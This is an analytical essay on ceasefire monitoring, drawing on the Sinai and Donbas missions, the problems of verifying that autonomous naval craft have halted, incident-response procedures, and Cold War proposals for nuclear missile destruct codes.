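After the war of October 1973, Israel still held most of the Sinai, including the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route for tanks across the peninsula. Under the Sinai II agreement of September 1975, Israel withdrew to the eastern end of the passes, and about 4,000 United Nations troops controlled a buffer zone between the armies. Israel's main fear was a surprise attack. Vannoni (1998), in *Sensors in the Sinai*, quotes the defence minister, Shimon Peres, as saying during the negotiations that Israel needed twelve hours' warning and that the withdrawal then under discussion would leave it with six.

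The agreement required American civilians to report any movement of armed forces, other than the UN's, into either pass. They also had to check two surveillance stations, one Israeli and one Egyptian, which the agreement allowed inside the buffer zone with up to 250 staff each and nothing heavier than small arms. On the first inspection, in February 1976, the Americans found several prohibited weapons at the Israeli station, and these were gone three days later.

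The Americans only watched and reported. The UN was responsible for enforcement, according to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, a US State Department history. Congress, wary of new commitments after Vietnam, allowed no more than 200 Americans. The Sinai Field Mission had 172 in July 1976 and 160 in 1978, including 138 who worked for a contractor. Only 34 of the contractor's staff ran the watch stations and sensors, while the other 104 cooked, made repairs and did the other work needed to run the base.

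### How the mission checked an alarm

The mission was responsible for 620 square kilometres, but vehicles could enter the passes only at their four ends. Engineers laid four fields of sensors, one at each end, in four days. The fields contained between 200 and 300 sensors altogether, and the US Army had already used most of the types in Vietnam.

| Sensor | What set it off | Range |
|---|---|---|
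| Seismic | Vibration in the ground | 500 metres for a vehicle, 50 for a person |
| Acoustic | Sound, after three seismic alarms within 20 seconds | 100 metres for a vehicle, 30 for a person |
| Magnetic | Moving iron or steel | 15 to 20 metres for a truck, 3 to 4 for a person with a rifle |
| Strain cable | Weight on the ground above it | Up to several hundred metres of buried cable |
| Infrared | Something crossing a road or path | A gap of 3 to 17 metres |

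An alarm went through these steps:

1. The sensor sent a radio signal to the nearest watch station, where a recorder marked it on a strip of paper.
2. Two operators read the pattern to estimate the number, size, speed and direction of whatever was moving. The seismic sensors stood in rows of three at right angles to the road, so a heavy vehicle set off more of them than a light one.
3. The operators looked for it with binoculars or a night-vision scope. They could identify large vehicles up to 20 kilometres away by day and 5 by night.
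4. If they could not identify it, they alerted the nearest UN unit, which sent a patrol.
5. If it was a violation, the duty officer sent the same teletype message to Egypt, Israel and the UN. It could arrive within five minutes of the event.

The sensors detected about 200 vehicles or other objects a day, nearly all of them innocent. About 6,000 vehicles a month drove through the sensor fields with permission. Low-flying aircraft, earth tremors and jogging UN soldiers also set off alarms. *Camels not deterred by surveillance* describes how an official showed the reporter, Torgerson, the mark that camels' hooves left on the recording paper. Rodents gnawed the connectors to get at the salt from the technicians' sweat, until the technicians began wearing gloves.

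No watch station overlooked the field at the western end of the Giddi Pass, so the mission sent patrols there until it installed a remote-controlled television camera. Bedouin herders kept stealing the camera's batteries, which also fitted their televisions.

By late January 1980 the mission had reported 90 violations, all of them minor. At 200 detections a day, that is about one violation for every 3,200 detections. If the sensors had sent their alarms straight to Cairo and Jerusalem, each government would have received about 200 false alarms of an attack a day, so it was essential that people first identify what had set off the sensors, even though this was slow.

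The mission attributed 67 of the violations to Israel and two to Egypt. The rest were 19 flights by unidentified aircraft and two intrusions by unidentified people. The counts don't prove that Israel committed more violations, because the monitored area touched the Israeli line but began about eight kilometres from the Egyptian one. An Israeli patrol that strayed across its line set off the sensors at once, while an Egyptian patrol could go about eight kilometres past its own line undetected. Blue and Red would have to place their sensors evenly, or the violation counts would make one side look worse.

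### Why both sides accepted the reports

Geography made monitoring manageable in the Sinai. A column of tanks moving at 30 kilometres an hour needs 50 minutes to drive through the 25-kilometre Giddi Pass, so a report that took five minutes still left time to react. In the strait, aircraft can approach from any direction and at any height, and a flash war could spread to every craft before a five-minute report arrived.

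Trust in the monitoring depended on who did it. Egypt had ordered an earlier UN force out of the Sinai in May 1967, weeks before a war, so Israel would not rely on the UN alone. McManaway, an American official who helped set up the mission, recalls in an oral history published by ADST, an association for diplomatic studies, that both sides wanted an American presence between them. When Washington later suggested hiring staff from other countries, both governments objected. The mission also took care to treat them alike, even housing the director's family in Cairo and the deputy director's in Jerusalem.

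The presence of the Americans may have mattered more than their equipment. *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the mission had met the terms set for it. But the auditors, whom Vannoni quotes, considered its surveillance and reporting "of secondary importance to the actual American presence". They thought fewer people could have run the system if presence had not been the aim.

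Ensio Siilasvuo, the Finnish general who commanded the UN force, was even less impressed. In his memoirs, he calls the technology "surprisingly modest and old-fashioned" and notes that it covered only a tiny part of the desert. Vannoni replies that the passes were the part that mattered, and that simple, unclassified equipment was easier for both sides to understand and trust. A more advanced system might have made them suspect the Americans were spying.

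The rules also left little room for dispute. An unescorted vehicle in the passes was a violation whatever its driver intended, so the staff seldom had to use their judgement.

Some of the mission's most useful reports explained events that were not violations. When Israeli small-arms practice or Egyptian construction blasting made the other side fear that fighting had resumed, the mission quickly explained the noise. Both armies later used the mission to give notice of artillery practice near the buffer zone. In the strait, a monitor that could identify a sudden burst of movement as a rescue or a navigation fault might prevent more fighting than one that only recorded violations.

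The sensors' contribution to the calm is hard to judge because both governments wanted the agreement to hold. They signed a peace treaty in March 1979, and the mission closed the sensor system ten months later, after spending $92.7 million. Vannoni accepts that states generally keep such agreements when it suits their political interests, and treats monitoring as a way to check compliance.

### Cameras and drones in Donbas

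The Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine had none of these advantages. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia and Ukraine, created it in 2014. Its unarmed civilian monitors watched the ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons that the parties had agreed to in Minsk in 2014 and 2015. It was the world's largest dedicated third-party ceasefire monitoring operation, according to *Ceasefire monitoring under fire* (Verjee, 2022).

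The monitors were still too few for the area, and the work was dangerous. ZIF, a German centre for peace operations, says the mission turned to technology partly to keep its staff safe. Sometimes the monitors could not leave their base at all. Grand-Clément's 2022 study for UNIDIR, *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification*, mentions an occasion when people blocked them.

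The mission used several kinds of equipment:

- Small drones extended the view of a patrol. Drones of this type typically fly about five kilometres from their operators.
- Long-range drones looked for heavy weapons well behind the front line. Current models can stay up for 20 hours or more.
- Fixed cameras, both ordinary and infrared, filmed important places day and night.
- Acoustic sensors and satellite images supplemented the rest.

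Night coverage was particularly valuable. *Enabling Peace* (Kemp, 2026), a paper on how technology might help monitor a future ceasefire in Ukraine, notes that many violations happen after dark, when a patrol sees little. A fixed camera covers only one place, though, and people can interfere with it. *The past and future of the drones that monitor ceasefires in Ukraine*, by the Center for Public Integrity, describes how lights and laser pointers could obstruct the cameras. It adds that the interference was informative, since it showed that somebody nearby did not want to be filmed.

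Drones proved harder to use. The mission began flying them in October 2014, six months after it was created, and combatants shot at them or jammed them almost twice a week, according to *Technological Innovation in the OSCE*, an article by Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka. At least once, somebody took a small drone from its operators at gunpoint. Long-range flights stopped for a time and resumed in March 2018. In June the mission released a video of surface-to-air missiles flying at one of these drones. Between late October 2018 and mid-April 2019 it lost three of them to gunfire, missiles or jamming, which reduced what it could observe.

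The mission nevertheless documented more than 1.5 million ceasefire violations between 2016 and 2021, according to *Presence without Power*, a 2025 brief from the Berlin think tank GPPi. That is an average of about 680 a day, while the Sinai mission reported one every 16 days. The Donbas figure is higher partly because a single explosion or burst of gunfire counted as a violation, so one artillery duel could produce hundreds, but the difference is far too large for counting methods alone to explain.

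The total is also a poor guide to whether compliance was improving. It rises when the mission installs a camera at a busy spot and falls when it loses a drone, even if the actual number of violations stays the same. To compare two months, analysts would need to know how much of the front the mission was watching in each, and at what hours.

### Working out who fired

Recording an explosion is easier than establishing who caused it, and Verjee lists the mission's inability to attribute responsibility among its limitations. A microphone can detect a shot without identifying who fired it. Footage of tracer rounds crossing the line from west to east shows the direction of fire, but the gunner may have been answering a shot from outside the frame.

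If a drone films a howitzer in an area that one side controls and has promised to clear of heavy weapons, there is little doubt about whose it is. Monitors do not have to catch it firing, because its presence is a violation, as an unescorted truck's was in the Sinai passes. Sensors are therefore much more useful for enforcing rules about where weapons may be than rules about who may shoot.

The mission varied in how directly it attributed attacks on its own drones, as two public statements cited by Dorn and Giardullo (2020) show. After a shooting near Stanytsia Luhanska in May 2016, it named the Ukrainian armed forces. After another near Ternove in March 2018, it said that "armed men" had fired and that the government did not control the place, which points to the Russian-backed side without naming it. The mission added that this was the sixth week in a row in which someone had fired small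 arms at one of its drones.

Jamming is harder to attribute than gunfire, because the drone's operators may know only that they have lost the signal or the satellite fix. The jamming may also not be aimed at the monitors, since soldiers may jam every drone within range to protect themselves.

*Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification and the Use of Technology* (2024), by the mission's former deputy head, Alexander Hug, is the most detailed study of these problems. Hug asks whether information from machines is more trustworthy than information from people, and what it achieves when the parties have little will to stop fighting. He found that technology extended the mission's reach, made detection more likely and helped answer accusations that human monitors were biased. But "more information does not automatically lead to greater compliance", he writes, unless the parties have agreed on how to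 attribute violations and follow them up. Kemp draws on these findings.

Hug thus treats attribution as something the parties have to agree on, since sensors alone cannot establish it. Recordings become proof only if both sides have agreed beforehand on what counts as proof. Grand-Clément reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing 18 technologies. Most of those in use collect data, which helps with monitoring, but machines seem less suited to verification.

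Blue and Red would face the same difficulty with a drone that fires during a halt. A recording could show the shot and perhaps the drone's markings. The two sides would have to agree in peacetime whether that evidence was enough to hold the owner responsible, or whether the owner could excuse the shot by saying the drone had missed the signal.

### Whether watching improves compliance

Grand-Clément cites a finding that ceasefires with monitors last longer, and adds that about 70% of ceasefires have no arrangement for monitoring and verification. Wikipedia's *Ceasefire monitoring and verification* summarises an explanation by the researchers Govinda Clayton and Valerie Sticher. A violation does more political damage to the side responsible if monitors can name it. Monitors can also distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack, as the Americans did with the blasting in the Sinai, and give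 early warning that a ceasefire is breaking down.

Accepting monitors also gives the other side some reassurance of good faith, because a government that plans a surprise attack has more to lose by letting observers in. But this also weakens the statistical evidence for monitoring. If governments that mean to keep a ceasefire are more willing to accept monitors, monitored ceasefires would last longer even if the monitors achieved nothing. Egypt and Israel may have been such governments.

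*Ceasefire monitoring* (Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham, 2021), which drew on workshops with practitioners, concluded that monitoring can be crucial but found no standard guidance on what makes it effective.

Verjee argues in a 2025 article, *How Surveillance Motivates New Violence*, that remote sensing can lead to more violence during a ceasefire. The article draws on 52 interviews and written exchanges with former ceasefire monitors and concentrates on Donbas before the 2022 invasion. The most direct effect is new violence against the equipment itself, such as missiles fired at monitoring drones.

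According to Verjee, remote sensing can also devalue older methods such as patrols and interviews. Kemp, citing Verjee, warns that a party may then dismiss any violation that no camera recorded. Verjee adds that surveillance may accidentally improve the parties' military abilities. For example, a public report of where shells landed could help the gunners who fired them correct their aim.

*Theorizing conflict opponent noncompliance from ceasefire monitoring* (2025) extends the argument beyond drones and cameras, proposing that even credible third-party monitoring may motivate some violations. It offers a theory of how monitoring could backfire but does not measure how often this happens.

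Both camps can cite the attacks on the mission's drones as evidence. Kemp suggests that combatants attacked the cameras and drones to blind the international community, which supports the idea that detection matters to them. But they responded to detection by attacking the observer, whereas deterrence theory predicts that they would stop violating the ceasefire.

Attacks on equipment appear to have been a small part of the violence. Combatants attacked drones almost twice a week in the mission's early years, while the mission recorded an average of about 4,800 violations a week between 2016 and 2021. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, and it understates the harm these attacks did because every lost drone left part of the front unwatched.

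Nobody can measure how many violations would have happened without the mission. Verjee's interviews are good evidence that surveillance provoked some attacks, but former monitors can only infer why soldiers fired, and they cannot count the attacks that soldiers decided against. Comparing Donbas with the Sinai does not resolve this, because the two conflicts differed in almost every way, including whether the governments wanted peace. The comparison does show that better sensors are no substitute for consent, since the Donbas mission had drones that were unavailable to the Americans in the 1970s, yet the ceasefire it monitored never properly held.

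### A body that follows up violations

Many practitioners support monitoring only if a body deals with what the monitors find. Kemp argues that without consequences, technology only reports bad behaviour in real time, which makes the ceasefire and its monitors look weak. The Loop's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* observes that better monitoring did not necessarily improve compliance in Donbas. It recommends that a new mission have explicit authority to name violators in public, because ambiguity gives both sides a reason to cheat. It also recommends a joint commission in which officers from the two armies can settle minor violations directly.

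Sinai II had a Joint Commission from the beginning, which brought Egyptian and Israeli representatives together in the buffer zone under a UN chairman. It normally met every month, and either side could call a special meeting within 24 hours. The commission could not punish anyone, but it resolved the violations that the Americans reported. Each government knew that the other had received the same report at the same time, so neither could easily deny the facts.

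Donbas had a joint centre where Ukrainian and Russian officers were supposed to coordinate the ceasefire, but Russia withdrew its officers in December 2017. The monitors kept counting violations for another four years. GPPi warns that monitoring can create an illusion of progress when the political talks behind it have stalled, as they had in Donbas. Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 ended the monitoring, and Russia then voted against extending the mission's mandate.

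## Checking that autonomous weapons have stopped, and handling violations

In the Sinai and Donbas, a truck or howitzer in the wrong place was a violation in itself. An autonomous boat that has obeyed a halt is harder to judge, because from outside it may look exactly like one waiting to attack.

### What an outsider can observe

Shugart's 2024 report for CNAS sorts the properties of uncrewed craft by how easily another state could verify them. Shugart intended this sorting for peacetime rules, but it also shows which promises in a halt the other side could check.

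| Possible to verify | Hard to verify |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude, if the craft is visible | Whether a person or software is in control |
| Markings and lights | Whether the craft would fire if attacked or approached |
| Radio broadcasts, by comparison with other sensors | Which state owns it, and whether a contractor runs it |
| On some craft, what weapons they carry | How many craft are in the area |
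| Everyday behaviour towards other craft | How the owner would react to losing it |

Autonomy is mostly software, so a boat that steers itself looks the same as one steered from shore. A missile launch can be observed by its flash and radar track, but by then the missile is already in flight.

Uncrewed craft are hard to count because they are small and some are designed to avoid detection. Red could watch 200 Blue craft stop without knowing whether Blue had another 30 nearby. This weakens a staged withdrawal, because each side can count the other's craft that leave but only estimate how many remain.

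A navy could learn some of the hidden rules by provoking a craft and recording its reaction. Shugart calls the result "stimulative intelligence". During a halt, Red might send a boat straight at a silent Blue one to find out whether it would shoot. If the Blue boat fired, it could restart the fight, so the terms of the halt should set a minimum distance between the two sides' craft.

Cameras and radar should also be able to check the other terms. For example, Blue could promise that its boats will stop, centre their guns and show a light, rather than that they will be "disarmed", which cameras and radar cannot confirm. But a gun can swing back in seconds, so a better measure is how long a craft would need to attack again. A boat that has withdrawn 100 kilometres needs about 80 minutes to return at 40 knots, and a drone flying the same distance at 180 kilometres an hour needs 33. A drone in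 a locked store needs longer still, and Kemp suggests surrounding such stores with sensors that detect anything going in or out.

### Why a weapon cannot prove what its software will do

Companies already check remotely that their computers are running unaltered software, a technique called remote attestation. Applied to a Blue boat, it would work like this:

1. Red sends the boat a random number, so that Blue cannot replay an old answer.
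2. A security chip on the boat calculates a hash of the software that is running.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a private key that never leaves it.
4. Red checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version both sides approved.

The signature proves only that the chip produced the answer, so whether the answer can be trusted depends on who built the chip. If Blue built it, Blue could design it to report the approved hash whatever software was running. If Red built it, Blue would have to install an enemy's chip in every weapon, and the chip might secretly encode the boat's position in its signatures or contain a hidden off switch.

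A neutral manufacturer would help only if both sides could check its work. They could cut open a random sample of chips and install the rest. If somebody had doctored a tenth of a large batch, a sample of 20 would miss every doctored chip about 12% of the time. The alteration is also hard to find under a microscope, and Blue could swap the chips after receiving them.

Even if the chip's reports are accurate, they cover only the computer it can measure, so Blue could connect the gun to a second one. Red would also need to read the approved software to be sure it was harmless, which would reveal Blue's tactics. Even then, Blue could load a different version a minute after passing the check.

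Researchers have also designed checks that need no special chip. These checks time the computer as it calculates a checksum of its memory, and altered software takes longer because it has to hide the changes. But Red would again need to know about hardware that its opponent built, in this case exactly which processor was in the boat, because a faster one could hide the delay.

Removing a part is more convincing than any of these methods, which is why the Allies had German crews throw their breechblocks overboard in 1945. An uncrewed boat would have to go to a port where people could remove the part while inspectors watched, so this method is useful for a pause of weeks but not one of minutes.

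### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent work on monitoring concerns a possible ceasefire in Ukraine. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, puts the line of conflict at about 3,300 kilometres. At the ratio of past peacekeeping missions, it would need roughly 330,000 peacekeepers. The report rules this out as impossible and instead recommends a neutral mission with its own cameras, radars, drones and tethered balloons. Russia and Ukraine already have plenty of sensors, so the purpose of this equipment is to give the neutral monitors a better view.

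For the Black Sea, they propose buoys with cameras to mark boundaries near the shore, radar on balloons above the coast, and uncrewed patrol boats that can call in a long-range drone. All the data would go to one centre, where AI would help interpret them so that fewer people were needed. The same arrangement could cover the strait, although the patrol boats would be contentious. Kemp expects both sides to be very suspicious of uncrewed vessels near them, since Ukraine in particular has used such vessels to attack.

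Kemp also suggests coastal radars, which commonly have a range of 180 to 200 kilometres. However, a radar on a mast 100 metres above the sea loses a boat two metres high behind the horizon at just under 50 kilometres, so Blue and Red would also need the balloons.

Kemp would ideally ban both sides' drones from the buffer zone, or at least from flying there below an agreed altitude, such as 3,000 metres. The two armies would withdraw their jammers and air defences far enough to keep the monitors' drones safe. The monitors would reserve a few radio channels, or "green lanes", for themselves. They would use receivers around the edge of the zone to listen for other transmissions, and might have authority to jam an intruding drone's link while leaving the green lanes clear.

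Attackers have a reason to use a green lane, because it is the only place where the monitors will not jam drones. The design therefore also needs a way to identify authorised drones. Kemp takes up a suggestion that each one broadcast a rapidly changing digital signature, which both parties could check against a shared register. A drone without the right signature would trigger an alarm. The signatures would be hard to fake because they are made with a secret key, though Kemp credits blockchain for this.

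These measures work best against drones that a person controls by radio. Jamming does not stop fibre-optic or autonomous drones. An autonomous drone can also fly without transmitting, so the receivers would not detect it and only radar, cameras or microphones could. The proposals therefore also include interceptor drones and nets.

Explosions are easier to detect than silent drones. Kemp describes systems that use technology from the nuclear test ban network to pick up small vibrations in the ground and air, and notes that seismic equipment on land can detect explosions at sea. Several sensors can locate a blast by comparing arrival times. Sound travels about 340 metres a second in air, so a blast 3.4 kilometres from one microphone and 6.8 kilometres from another reaches the farther one ten seconds later.

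If the sensors also detect the gun firing, they can show where the shot came from. But a loitering munition may fly for an hour before it strikes, so investigators can learn little from its launch about when or why it chose its target.

Blue and Red might still be willing to host such sensors because, as Kemp points out, sensors on a party's own side of the line are most likely to detect the other side's violations. Charap and colleagues want the agreement to treat interference with a sensor as a violation. That rule would cover attacks like those on equipment in Donbas, though jamming would still be hard to attribute.

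*Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (Bosack, 2026) describes South Korean plans for drones, robot dogs and remotely controlled guns in the zone between the two Koreas. In the final phase, the systems would operate autonomously, and people would step in only when there were problems. Seoul has not discussed the plan with North Korea, and the 1953 armistice has no provisions on uncrewed systems. Bosack, a former official of the commission that supervises the armistice, recommends that the agreement list every permitted system and its function, and that a person stay in control of anything that can use force.

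Mediators are also starting to get advice on the subject. UNIDIR's *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (23 November 2026) covers the challenges drones pose to ceasefires and offers options for negotiators and monitors.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose software monitors each of Red's 200 craft and, in any hour, has a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting that a given craft has broken the halt. Over 24 hours, 200 craft make 4,800 craft-hours, so the software produces 4.8 false alarms a day on average.

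Suppose Red breaks the halt once every ten days and the software detects 90% of violations. In ten days, Blue receives 48 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones, so only 1.8% of the alarms are real. If Blue retaliated automatically, it would attack craft that had obeyed the halt about 53 times for every violation it answered.

Solving this with better software would be very hard. For even half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in about 53,000 craft-hours, or one every six years for each craft. As an example of the errors to expect, Bosack notes that when North Korean soldiers do manual work in the demilitarised zone, their axes can look like small arms on a thermal camera.

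Checking each alarm with a different kind of sensor is more promising. In the table below, the checks are independent, and each additional one confirms 90% of real violations and 5% of false alarms. These rates are invented.

| Checks in total | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 1.8% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 25% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.012 | 86% | 27% |

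With three checks, most alarms are worth acting on, but Blue misses more than a quarter of the violations. The checks also have to fail for different reasons. A false satellite-navigation signal could make a boat broadcast the wrong position and send a patrol drone to the wrong place, so the two reports would agree but both be wrong. Radar and a camera would be a better pair.

False alarms are mainly a problem for long pauses. The same software has about a 10% chance of producing a false alarm during a 30-minute halt, but if the governments keep renewing the halt for a month, they will have to deal with about 144 of them.

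With these figures, three unrelated false alarms would fall in the same minute only about once in 300 years. A Blue officer who sees three Red craft apparently attack together should therefore assume either that the attack is real or that the alarms share a cause, such as a software fault or spoofing. If there is only one alarm, the officer can wait for a second sensor and a telephone call before acting on it.

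### One round across the Thai–Cambodian border

Fighting between Thailand and Cambodia in December 2025 killed dozens of people, according to RTÉ's *Thailand says Cambodia violated truce with cross-border 'accident'* (2026). At 7:40 a.m. on 6 January 2026, ten days into a ceasefire, Thai troops heard a single shot from the Cambodian side, and a round landed near Hill 469 in Ubon Ratchathani province. Shrapnel slightly injured one Thai soldier. The Nation's *Army warns Cambodia of immediate retaliation after cross-border fire* calls the projectile a grenade round, while the Thai government's *Royal Thai Army Warns Cambodia to Uphold Ceasefire* (2026) calls it mortar ammunition.

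Cambodia's defence ministry gave a different account. Its press release, reported in AKP's *Cambodia Clarifies Border Explosion Incident, Reaffirms Full Commitment to Ceasefire* (2026), said that an explosion in a pile of rubbish at a Cambodian position at 7:27 a.m. injured two Cambodian soldiers, one of them seriously. The Star's *Cross-border ‘strike’ sparks protest* (2026) notes that the ministry's spokesperson did not mention the strike Thailand alleged, but said the two countries' border teams had consulted and dealt with the matter.

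Cambodian troops had meanwhile contacted the Thai unit and blamed an operational error. Cambodia formally told Thailand that a leftover munition had exploded while soldiers were burning rubbish during a clean-up, according to The Nation's *Cambodia tells Thailand blast near Chong Bok was an accident* (2026). The accounts could be consistent if the burning rubbish launched a round across the border, but the two reported times are 13 minutes apart. Acoustic sensors with a shared clock could have shown whether there were one or two explosions and where, but not whether anyone meant to fire.

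Thailand did not shoot back. The Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement on Cambodian Forces Firing into Chong Bok Area* (2026) condemned Cambodia's negligence and said the ministry had immediately contacted the Cambodian side to verify the facts. The ministry also planned a formal protest asking for an explanation, accountability and an apology, which it considered necessary even if a soldier was injured by accident. The army warned that it might retaliate in proportion if it happened again. Six days later, the Thai Public Relations Department's *Summary of the Weekly Press Briefing on Thai-Cambodian Border Situation* (2026) credited quick contact at central and local levels with calming the situation.

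Thailand had shown less restraint in a similar dispute two months earlier. Bosack recounts that after a mine exploded in the border area in November 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia of a violation and suspended its own obligations under an earlier peace accord the same day. One difference in January was that the Cambodian troops quickly got in touch and said they had not meant to fire. That probably helped, but Thailand may have had other reasons for restraint so soon after the December fighting.

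The soldiers on Hill 469 had time to make a call because they chose not to return fire. Autonomous craft with a broad self-defence rule would have fired back within seconds, and all 400 in the strait could have joined in before anyone explained about the rubbish.

### What to do after a shot

Blue and Red need a procedure that gives them the same opportunity. It could have six steps:

1. Allow a grace period: 100 seconds for missiles already in flight, 30 seconds for craft that received the signal late, and half an hour for underwater patrol craft.
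2. Notify. A side that learns one of its craft has fired, or has failed to stop, reports it by hotline within two minutes.
3. Keep holding fire, except to shoot down incoming munitions.
4. Investigate together. Both sides preserve recordings and wreckage, and a joint team reports within three days.
5. Respond in proportion, from a list agreed in peacetime.
6. Decide whether to continue, change or end the halt, on terms that are also agreed beforehand.

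The half-hour allowance for underwater craft is the easiest to abuse, because Red could use it for a last torpedo attack. Blue could insist that Red declare its underwater craft in advance, but their numbers are hard to verify. It may be more practical to let Blue's ships leave the area during that half hour and to investigate any torpedo hit, even one that does not count as a breach.

Notification also helps to tell the different kinds of violation apart:

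| | Straggler | Accident | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely pattern | One craft carries on as it did before the halt | A single shot or burst, often at nothing useful | Several craft attack a valuable target together |
| What the owner can do to show good faith | Give its last position and let the other side disable it | Report the shot and hand over the craft's records | Remove the officer responsible, if the government did not order it |
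| Proportionate response | Disable the craft and repeat the halt signal | Compensation, and no further use of that model until the owner repairs the fault | Release some craft to defend the target, or end the halt |

An offer to let the opponent disable a straggler is evidence that the straggler isn't part of a deliberate attack. If Red's boat really has missed the signal, Red loses little by giving it up, whereas a commander who is using the boat for an attack wants it to survive. The offer is weaker evidence in the case of loitering munitions, which are cheap and would destroy themselves anyway.

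An accident can look like a deliberate violation. Bosack warns of "runaway guns", which keep firing after the trigger is released until the ammunition runs out or somebody interrupts the supply. An uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to do that, so its gun might fire for half a minute during a halt without any order from the software. This is another reason for halted boats to centre their guns and turn their bows away from the other side.

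Red could still disguise attacks as accidents, one at a time. An investigation may never establish whether a particular incident was deliberate, but a limit on repeated incidents does not require proof of intent. For example, three accidents involving the same model within 90 days could oblige its owner to withdraw all craft of that model. Charap and colleagues recommend that repeated non-compliance automatically trigger renegotiation, partly because the parties to the Minsk agreements kept up the appearance of carrying them out after missing their deadlines.

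Kemp suggests that serious violations might require a drone inspection or a joint visit by monitors and representatives of both parties. Digital watermarks and a record of who has handled each file would make the recordings harder to fake. The agreement must also define what the team investigates, because reporting every burst of small-arms fire would be unmanageable. If the team publishes violations without saying who was responsible, each side can pick out the ones that seem to be the other's fault.

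On the Thai–Cambodian border, each government kept publishing its own findings. In July 2026 Cambodia accused Thai soldiers of throwing a grenade into one of its positions. The Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs denied this in *Thailand Rejects Allegations Concerning an Explosion on Cambodian Territory* (2026), citing a check with Thailand's own units, which was unlikely to persuade Cambodia. Even so, the ministry said in late August, in *Thailand Strictly Adheres to the Ceasefire Agreement and Rejects Cambodia’s Allegations* (2026), that Thailand was still keeping to the December agreement. A ceasefire can evidently survive disagreement about the facts for some time if neither side treats each incident as a reason to abandon it.

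The halt between Blue and Red should therefore continue by default while the joint team works. Either government could end it, but only by a signed message that takes effect after, say, ten minutes. A navy planning a surprise attack would ignore this rule. The delay would mainly help a government that had lost confidence in the halt but did not want a battle, since the other side could use the ten minutes to call, offer an explanation or move its ships out of range.

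## Whether states would build in a halt their opponent can trigger

These procedures matter only if both navies install the halt. The best evidence on whether they would is the US Air Force's refusal to fit its nuclear missiles with receivers for a destruct code, which would have let the United States blow up a missile it had launched by mistake. Accepting that code would have been a much smaller concession than accepting a halt the opponent can trigger, because the opponent would never have held the code.

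### Destruct codes for nuclear missiles

In an agreement signed on 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union had already accepted a duty that such codes would have helped them meet. A country that launched a nuclear weapon by accident or without authority had to notify the other immediately and make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". Missiles on test flights carried explosives that a safety officer could set off by radio, but missiles on duty did not. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, reports finding no study of how to destroy a stray missile after searching the archives of the Air Force and its contractors and asking former officials such as Robert McNamara.

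Frankel's own design had five steps:

1. Satellites, radar or sensors near the silo detect the launch and alert a control centre.
2. The people with authority to order a launch decide whether this one was unauthorised.
3. The centre sends the missile a random 32-bit number through a satellite.
4. The missile compares this with the number in its memory and destroys itself if they match.
5. The owner tells the threatened country the missile's position, time and path, so that it can watch the destruction.

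Because each number is random, an enemy who records one learns nothing about the next. There are about 4.3 billion possibilities, and the missile would accept only a limited number of tries. With 100 tries, an enemy would have a one in 43 million chance of guessing correctly. But an enemy could also block the real number by using up all the tries on wrong ones. The one-time halt codes for the strait are 32 bytes long, eight times the length of Frankel's, so they need no limit.

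The radio link would be modest. Frankel allowed for 50 different codes, each sent six times, or 9,600 bits in total. Sending these over ten minutes, with long gaps, needs a link of 160 bits a second, which a satellite in high orbit could provide with a transmitter of at most 12 watts. The calculation allows for receiver noise but not for jamming. If the same satellite sent a halt to a drone in the strait, the drone would receive a signal about 370,000 times stronger from a 10-watt jammer five kilometres away. Jamming matters less for a stray missile, because the country in its path wants the code to get through.

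Disarming the warhead would have been cheaper than destroying it, but the threatened country would still have seen a missile coming and might have retaliated before it landed. The owner could also fake a conventional explosion to make it look as if the warhead had been destroyed. Frankel therefore considered detonating the warhead itself at very low yield, far above the earth, where X-ray detectors in orbit could confirm its destruction.

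To make theft harder, separate centres would hold the codes for different missiles, or parts of the same code. But McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". Frankel's answer was a separate "disable code", which the government could send once it had irrevocably decided to attack. The missile would obey its destruct code in peacetime and during a crisis, but after receiving the disable code it would ignore even a genuine destruct code, and nobody could reverse this by radio. A spy who had stolen every destruct code could not then use them, provided that the disable code reached each missile before the spy's message did.

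### Why the Air Force refused

Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, feared that the Soviets would find a way to blow up all its missiles in flight, according to Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents. Allen and Levin (2024) cite this history in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*. They also quote General Thomas Power, a former head of the command, who said that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let agents with the right knowledge "dud" the weapon.

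The fear of spies was reasonable. Christopher Cooke, an Air Force officer, gave the Soviets information about launch codes and attack options. In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Schlosser's book, Blair (2014) points out that the damage went far beyond Cooke's own type of missile because the whole nuclear force used the same codes. The codes included a word that appeared in every attack order, so the Soviets could have recognised an order before American crews had finished checking it. The military changed the word once the full extent of the betrayal came out.

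Frankel found retired submarine commanders "extremely uncomfortable" with destruct codes, mainly because the codes would make the weapons more complex and less reliable. They objected even more to locks that would stop a captain from launching without a code. A navy might similarly accept a halt that acts on drones already in the air more readily than a lock that stops its officers from launching them.

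Some officers now disagree with Power. Allen is a retired four-star Marine general, and he and Levin, who runs a technology company, argue that radio security has improved enough to give the president a secure, one-way abort link. They would add it to the missiles due to replace the current land-based force. But their argument depends on nobody having tampered with the missile's chips. As of 2024, 34 years after Frankel's article, the United States still had no way to recall or destroy a nuclear missile after launch.

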